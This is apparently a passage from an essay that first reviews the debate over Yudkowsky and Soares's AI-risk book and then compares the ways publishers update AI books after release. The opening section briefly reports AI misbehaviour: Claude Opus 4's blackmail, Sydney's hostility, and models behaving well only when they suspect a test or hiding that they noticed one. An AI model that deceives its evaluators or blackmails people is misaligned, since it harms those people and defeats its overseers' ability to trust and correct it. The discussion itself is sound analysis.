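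In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases they think fit their theory, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4. They also write that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any good behaviour this way. They give the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office and might be planning to poison everyone, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. They add that the bad behaviour on the list is rare and looks human rather than alien.

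It can be reasonable to give bad behaviour more weight than good. Suppose that, after the same training, a model with good aims behaves well in 99% of tests and a model with bad aims does so in 95%. The two possible results of one test then have very different weights:

good behaviour favours good aims by 0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04 to 1
bad behaviour favours bad aims by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 to 1

Small amounts of evidence add up, though. A hundred good results in a row would favour good aims by about 62 to 1 if the tests were independent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore discount one friendly conversation, but they need a further reason to discount millions. One possible reason is that a model might behave well only when it suspects a test, in which case all the tests would miss the same problem. Researchers can already investigate this part of the argument, and Anthropic has found cases in which Claude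 believed it was being tested and did not say so.

Some commenters on the essay defended arguments from logic. One wrote that certain dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter thought that being able to describe how a model could deceive its trainers is reason enough to worry, even if current models can't do it. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a weaker reason for near certainty.

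Sceptics' lasting claims need the same scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about predictive AI can be tested directly. Researchers could have software predict which of several thousand people will lose their jobs, then compare the predictions with what happened. If the software was nearly always right, the claim would be wrong. But "hard to predict" is vague, so for a fair test, an author would have to say in advance what accuracy would refute the claim.

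### Arguments older than language models

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review, Collier objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's story has barely changed since 2008. Yudkowsky then expected programmers to build AI by hand, and saw little potential in deep learning. He argued that a machine's values would change suddenly as it rapidly improved itself. In the new book, he and Soares instead expect alien values because developers grow AI without understanding it. Collier finds it suspicious that the technology changed completely while the conclusion stayed the same, and calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

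She thinks some of the new facts support the opposite conclusion. Language models learn from human writing, so they may also pick up human values. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot that became jealous and hostile towards a journalist in 2023, but they don't mention that developers have since made such behaviour very rare.

Their defenders answer that the original argument never depended on one kind of AI. If it is hard to give the right goals to a machine its makers fully understand, it should be harder with one that nobody understands. On this view, deep learning made an old problem worse, so we would expect the conclusion to stay the same. That is a fair answer to the charge of carrying over old arguments. But if the conclusion holds for every kind of AI, neither Sydney's outburst nor its improvement should much change our confidence in it.

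Max Harms of MIRI wrote a longer reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Collier had written that the case depends on AI improving very suddenly. Harms denies this and points out that in the story, Sable cannot improve itself much until people have already lost control. He thinks research on today's models is useful but not enough. He compares the situation to an asteroid heading for Earth, where engineers know a lot about spacecraft but might get only one chance to deflect it.

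In the discussion below that post, Collier accepted that her wording about sudden improvement had been inaccurate, but kept her main objection. If Sable only does more of what earlier models did, what developers learned from those models should help them contain it. She agrees that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high, but disputes that the book shows disaster to be certain, because gradual progress might give people enough time to learn.

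Collier doubts that the gradual route leads to disaster almost every time. The asteroid comparison shows that engineers may get only one attempt, but it does not show that they will almost certainly fail.

A more sympathetic review, at the AI news site Transformer, also asks for more evidence. It praises the core arguments as fairly intuitive but says Yudkowsky and Soares make too little use of experiments showing that many of their concerns have begun to come true. A commenter replied that the book's website has much more of this material. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wrote the book to stand on its own and put inessential detail online. The printed text therefore omits many references that would have dated, but someone who has only the printed copy sees little of the evidence on which their critics and defenders now disagree.

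## How publishers keep a book current

Some publishers let people read a book's text before printed copies reach the shops. Once the book is on sale, its publisher can correct individual sentences, publish extra material online, add pages at the front or back, or revise the whole text. Few of these updates reach people who already own the first printing.

### Corrections and supplements

An errata page lists a book's known mistakes and their corrections. *Errata*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, lists three mistakes, all in the first printing of both the American and British editions, which suggests that later printings have the corrections. Changes this small are easy to make at a reprint. "2024" takes up the same space as "2023", and "sometimes" is only four letters longer than "often". But the page also gives the usual yearly figure for computing power, 33%, and explaining it in the book would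 take several extra lines. A corrected copy might therefore have the right word but omit the figure.

Authors can put a correction online the day they learn of a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares don't date theirs, so outsiders can't tell how long they took to post them. A corrected printing has to wait until the publisher needs more copies. If a publisher sold, say, 20,000 copies of a first printing and 5,000 of a corrected one, four fifths of the owners would have the uncorrected text. Shops don't usually tell publishers who bought a book, so most of these owners learn of the correction only if they visit the website.

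An errata page covers only statements that were false when the book went to press. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about o1 was a fair impression in early 2025, so it doesn't belong there, even though a reader in late 2026 needs an update on it more than a correction to the launch year of a social-media bot.

An online supplement can add to a book without changing the printed text, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with the references and longer arguments on their website. Authors can write one before the book is printed. Nathan Lambert, who has led work on training language models at the Allen Institute for AI, did this for his book on RLHF. In *What I’ve been building*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he said that the content edits were done and the book would go to the printer in about two months. In the meantime, he was working on code and a course to accompany it.

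Narayanan and Kapoor put the 30-page first chapter of *AI Snake Oil* online before the book came out, and published exercises for it within a year. But a supplement stays current only while its authors remain interested. In September 2025 they updated *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, a post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, to explain that they had renamed the newsletter after their next project. That project is about the future effects of AI, while *AI Snake Oil* covers the present and near-term ones. Readers who had subscribed for updates to the book were now following the early stages of another book.

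### Afterwords and new prefaces

An afterword or a new preface is part of the book, so everyone who buys the new edition gets it, and adding one barely changes the typesetting. The contents list in *Frontmatter* shows that in the paperback of *AI Snake Oil*, the new preface has Roman page numbers and the epilogue comes after the last chapter, on pages 291 to 300. The eight chapters can keep their old page numbers, so the index entries and other people's citations still point to the right pages.

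The 2016 paperback of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds an afterword on recent developments in the field, in which he stresses the need to be aware of AI's risks. The first chapter still contains his forecast that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. The page file is stamped 2 February 2016, a few days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over the European champion and less than six weeks before the program defeated Lee Sedol. The paperback went on sale in India on 14 July, four months after Lee's defeat had proved the forecast wrong.

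There is a good case for leaving such a passage alone. Bostrom attached a date and a condition to the forecast, so it does not mislead a careful reader. Keeping the passage also lets readers check how good his forecasts were. If he had replaced it with the result of the match, people who read only the paperback could not have learned that he had expected slower progress.

Russell's readers waited almost twice as long for an update as Bostrom's did. Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain on 28 September 2023, nearly four years after the first edition and ten months after the release of ChatGPT. The reissue has a 26-page afterword on developments between 2019 and 2023, the period in which GPT-3, InstructGPT and ChatGPT were released. Russell also added a sentence to the preface mentioning the afterword.

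Putting new material in an afterword can confuse anyone who reads the book in order. In chapter 1, Russell still calls it "quite unlikely" that AI researchers will succeed in their long-term goals within the next few years. He wrote this for the 2019 edition, but a buyer of the reissue could easily count those years from 2023. The afterword starts almost 300 pages later. A date in the original sentence would have prevented the misunderstanding.

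Russell's research centre, CHAI, announced the new edition in *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), seven weeks after it went on sale, and mentioned only Britain. People who owned the 2019 hardback or the 2020 paperback had to come across a notice like this one and buy the book again to get 26 new pages. Because the reissue's copyright page describes it as a reprint and keeps the 2019 date, a citation to "Russell, 2019" could refer to a copy with or without the afterword.

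Narayanan and Kapoor updated their book faster, with the paperback of *AI Snake Oil* (2025) coming out about a year after the hardback. A reader's notes, *AI_SNAKE_OIL* (2026), quote several passages from the new preface. In them, Narayanan and Kapoor call themselves "cautiously optimistic" about chatbots and other generative AI, and recall that they already expected in the book that such tools would be useful to most people who do mental work. They are most enthusiastic about programming, where they use AI heavily, find it hard to imagine going back, and report that it can write "entire applications, albeit simple ones".

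Narayanan and Kapoor also warn in the preface that the pitfalls have become harder to avoid as the tools have become more capable, citing subtle bugs in code written by AI as an example. They add that people need time and experimentation to learn what AI can do for their own work.

The reader who took the notes finds the first part too glowing, and cites an experiment that Becker and colleagues published in July 2025, probably too late for the preface to discuss it. Software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust programmers' impressions of their own speed, including those of Narayanan and Kapoor. But the experiment tested the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones.

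The subtitle of *AI Snake Oil* promises to explain how to tell what AI can do from what it can't, so the same reader suspects that the preface was written to lower expectations. The suspicion is partly right, but it was reasonable to tell readers to experiment, because a printed list of what chatbots can do would have been out of date after the next few releases. The preface is also a fixed text, and its phrase "albeit simple ones" is likely to date quickly.

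### Revising the whole text

A paperback can also change the chapters themselves. The economist Robin Hanson expanded *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy run by emulated human brains, for its paperback. He says in the new preface, posted on Overcoming Bias as *Age of Em Paperback*, that he stayed obsessed with the subject after delivering the "final" version and collected a long file of possible additions. The paperback came out two years after the hardback, with 18% more words, over 42% more citations and five new sections.

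| Book | Wait after the first edition | New material |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Snake Oil* | About 1 year | A preface and a 10-page epilogue |
| *Superintelligence* | About 2 years | An afterword |
| *The Age of Em* | About 2 years | 18% more words, including five new sections |
| *Human Compatible* | Almost 4 years | A 26-page afterword |

Hanson's example shows that a revised paperback need not take longer than one with only an afterword. But revising takes more of the author's time, and the publisher has to typeset and index the book again. Page numbers also change, so a citation has to name the edition. Hanson mainly added more analysis, and admits that the revised book is only a bit easier to read.

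A reader who had bought the Kindle version asked below Hanson's post whether that copy would update to the new text, and another reader repeated the question. Electronic copies are the easiest to replace, but publishers can sell a new edition, so they have little reason to give it to earlier customers for free.

### Publishing online first

A textbook published online first avoids most of the publication gap for people willing to read on a screen. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* was free online at least seven months before the hardback came out. Its website also offers an audiobook and gives a single citation for the work, with the year 2024, the book's ISBN and the web address. If Hendrycks rewrote a paragraph online, a reader following that citation could not tell which version the citing author had read.

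An online text is easy to revise, but someone still has to revise it. Lambert's book on RLHF is a better test of whether authors do, because he kept a public changelog. Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)* describes how the book began as a website about training methods he could not find explained online. The table is based on the changelog in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, except for the printed book's date, which comes from its publisher, Manning.

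| Date | Web text | Manning's edition |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Lambert buys the web address | |
| August 2024 | First chapters | |
| April 2025 | First full draft, with a section on reasoning models | |
| June and July 2025 | More on reasoning models; new chapter on tool use | |
| November 2025 | | Preorders open |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Major revision, partly in response to Manning's editors | |
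| April 2026 | Final improvements, many of them taken from Manning's edition | Heading to print |
| July 2026 | Small corrections | Printed book on sale |

In *RLHF Book status update*, posted on 2 January 2026, Lambert reported that a month of revising the web text from top to bottom had lengthened it from about 150 pages to about 200. He had added newer training algorithms, changed many chapters to reflect current practice, and updated a table of technical reports on reasoning models. The post lists 26 of these reports, all from 2025. The newest was 17 days old when he posted, and no printed book could have included it that quickly.

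Online readers had the section on reasoning models 15 months before the printed book came out, and the chapter on tool use a year before. But the web text stopped changing much once the printed version was ready. In April Lambert warned readers to expect fewer changes because the book was going to print. The changelog had no later entry when he rebuilt the site on 25 July. A preprint of the book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), mentions that the web version still receives minor improvements and corrections.

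In July 2026, the free online version and the new printed version had nearly the same text. The printed version had a publication gap of about three months, counted from the end of content edits in April. That is close to the minimum for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so publishing online first did not get Lambert's book into print much faster. It did let people read the book in 2025, and it lets Lambert add a chapter later without waiting for a new edition.

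Publishing online did not guarantee that anyone would catch mistakes quickly. During his January revision, Lambert corrected several small errors in a diagram of RLHF that he had first published in a blog post in December 2022. By then, he expected readers to recognise the diagram. Manning's editors also checked the text, which is one reason for an author to want a publisher even when the whole book is already free.

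A changing text is also harder to cite. Lambert rearranged the web chapters in January 2026 to match the printed book and redirected the old addresses, so a link from 2025 can lead to a chapter with new contents and a new number. The preprint is dated April 2025 but mentions the July 2026 printing, so a reader who went by the date would think the text is more than a year older than it is. Saving each version under its own number and asking people to cite that number would solve this.

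Translators can also start earlier. Readers maintain an unofficial Simplified Chinese version of Lambert's web text, whereas the translators of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had to wait for the final English proofs. The publisher doesn't check an unofficial translation, though, and the volunteers have to keep up with every revision.

### Selling unfinished chapters

Publishers of computer books have sold unfinished manuscripts for years. O'Reilly began in 2006, and the Manning Early Access Program is similar. Customers buy the book while the author is writing it, read draft chapters, and receive the finished version later. A publisher that sells these books itself knows who the buyers are and can tell them when a new chapter is ready. This solves the worst problem with errata pages and afterwords, which is that people who own the old text seldom hear about them.

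In his welcome letter, Lambert presented the early-access edition of *The RLHF Book* as a polished version of the draft that was already public. But in January 2026 his changes appeared first on the free website, and he expected to transfer them to the early-access edition soon afterwards. Further improvements would go into the printed book. Early buyers were mainly paying for editing and the finished copy.

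Manning also includes early-access books in its subscriptions, which start at $19.99 a month, according to its page for Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). An imperfect explanation may be worth the money to a programmer who needs a method this month, but it is riskier for a student, who might read a draft chapter in November and not notice that the author corrected it in February. The change of title also makes it easy to mistake the draft and the printed book for separate works.

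Early access would probably suit a popular book less well. Selling draft chapters for a year would have helped Yudkowsky and Soares's most eager readers, but they wanted sales and publicity all at once, and early access would have spread both over many months. Lambert wrote for engineers and researchers who were already looking for this material, so he had less to lose from a gradual release.

### Selling copies before the shops

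OR Books used a simpler method for Lovely's *Obsolete*. People who ordered from the publisher paid 15% less and were due to receive their copies in May 2026, several weeks before the planned general release on 23 June. Lovely also hoped their orders would show there was an audience for the book.

When the general release moved to 15 September, direct customers went from getting the book weeks before shops to getting it three and a half to four and a half months before, assuming that OR Books sent their copies in May. If the text was final at the end of April, it was at most about a month old when they got it and four and a half months old when it reached shops. Even selling direct was too slow for the book to cover *Teaching Claude Why*.

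Selling direct can make later changes to a book easier. Lovely invited early readers to criticise *Obsolete* in public, and a publisher can put any corrections into the next printing. A publisher that sells direct also has its customers' addresses, so it could write to the owners of the first copies.

The main drawback is limited reach. Shoppers could not buy *Obsolete* in bookshops in June. Amazon does not accept reviews before a book's release, so Lovely had to ask direct customers to hold their Amazon reviews until the release date and warned them that the site would mark the reviews as unverified. The author also has to publicise the book twice or rely on early readers to remember it months later.

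### The means compared

The delays in the table come from the books discussed here, except that those for errata pages, reprints and supplements are estimates.

| Means | What it can change | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errata page | Single statements, online only | Days after someone reports the mistake | Most owners never see it |
| Corrected reprint | Words and figures that fit the same space | Until the publisher needs more copies | Copies already sold stay wrong |
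| Online supplement | Nothing in the book, but it can add any amount beside it | Days to months | Depends on the authors' continued interest |
| Afterword or new preface | Adds up to a few dozen pages | 1 to 4 years | Old chapters remain, and owners have to buy the book again |
| Fully revised paperback | Any part of the text | About 2 years | Much more work, and new page numbers |
| Web-first release | Any part of the text, at any time | None online; the printed copy follows months later | Hard to cite, and the author may stop revising |
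| Early access | Any part of the text until the final edits | Soon after the author revises a chapter | Customers pay for a draft that may contain mistakes |
| Direct sale before the shops | Nothing, but it shortens the wait | Copies arrive weeks or months before general release | Reaches few people who don't already know the book |
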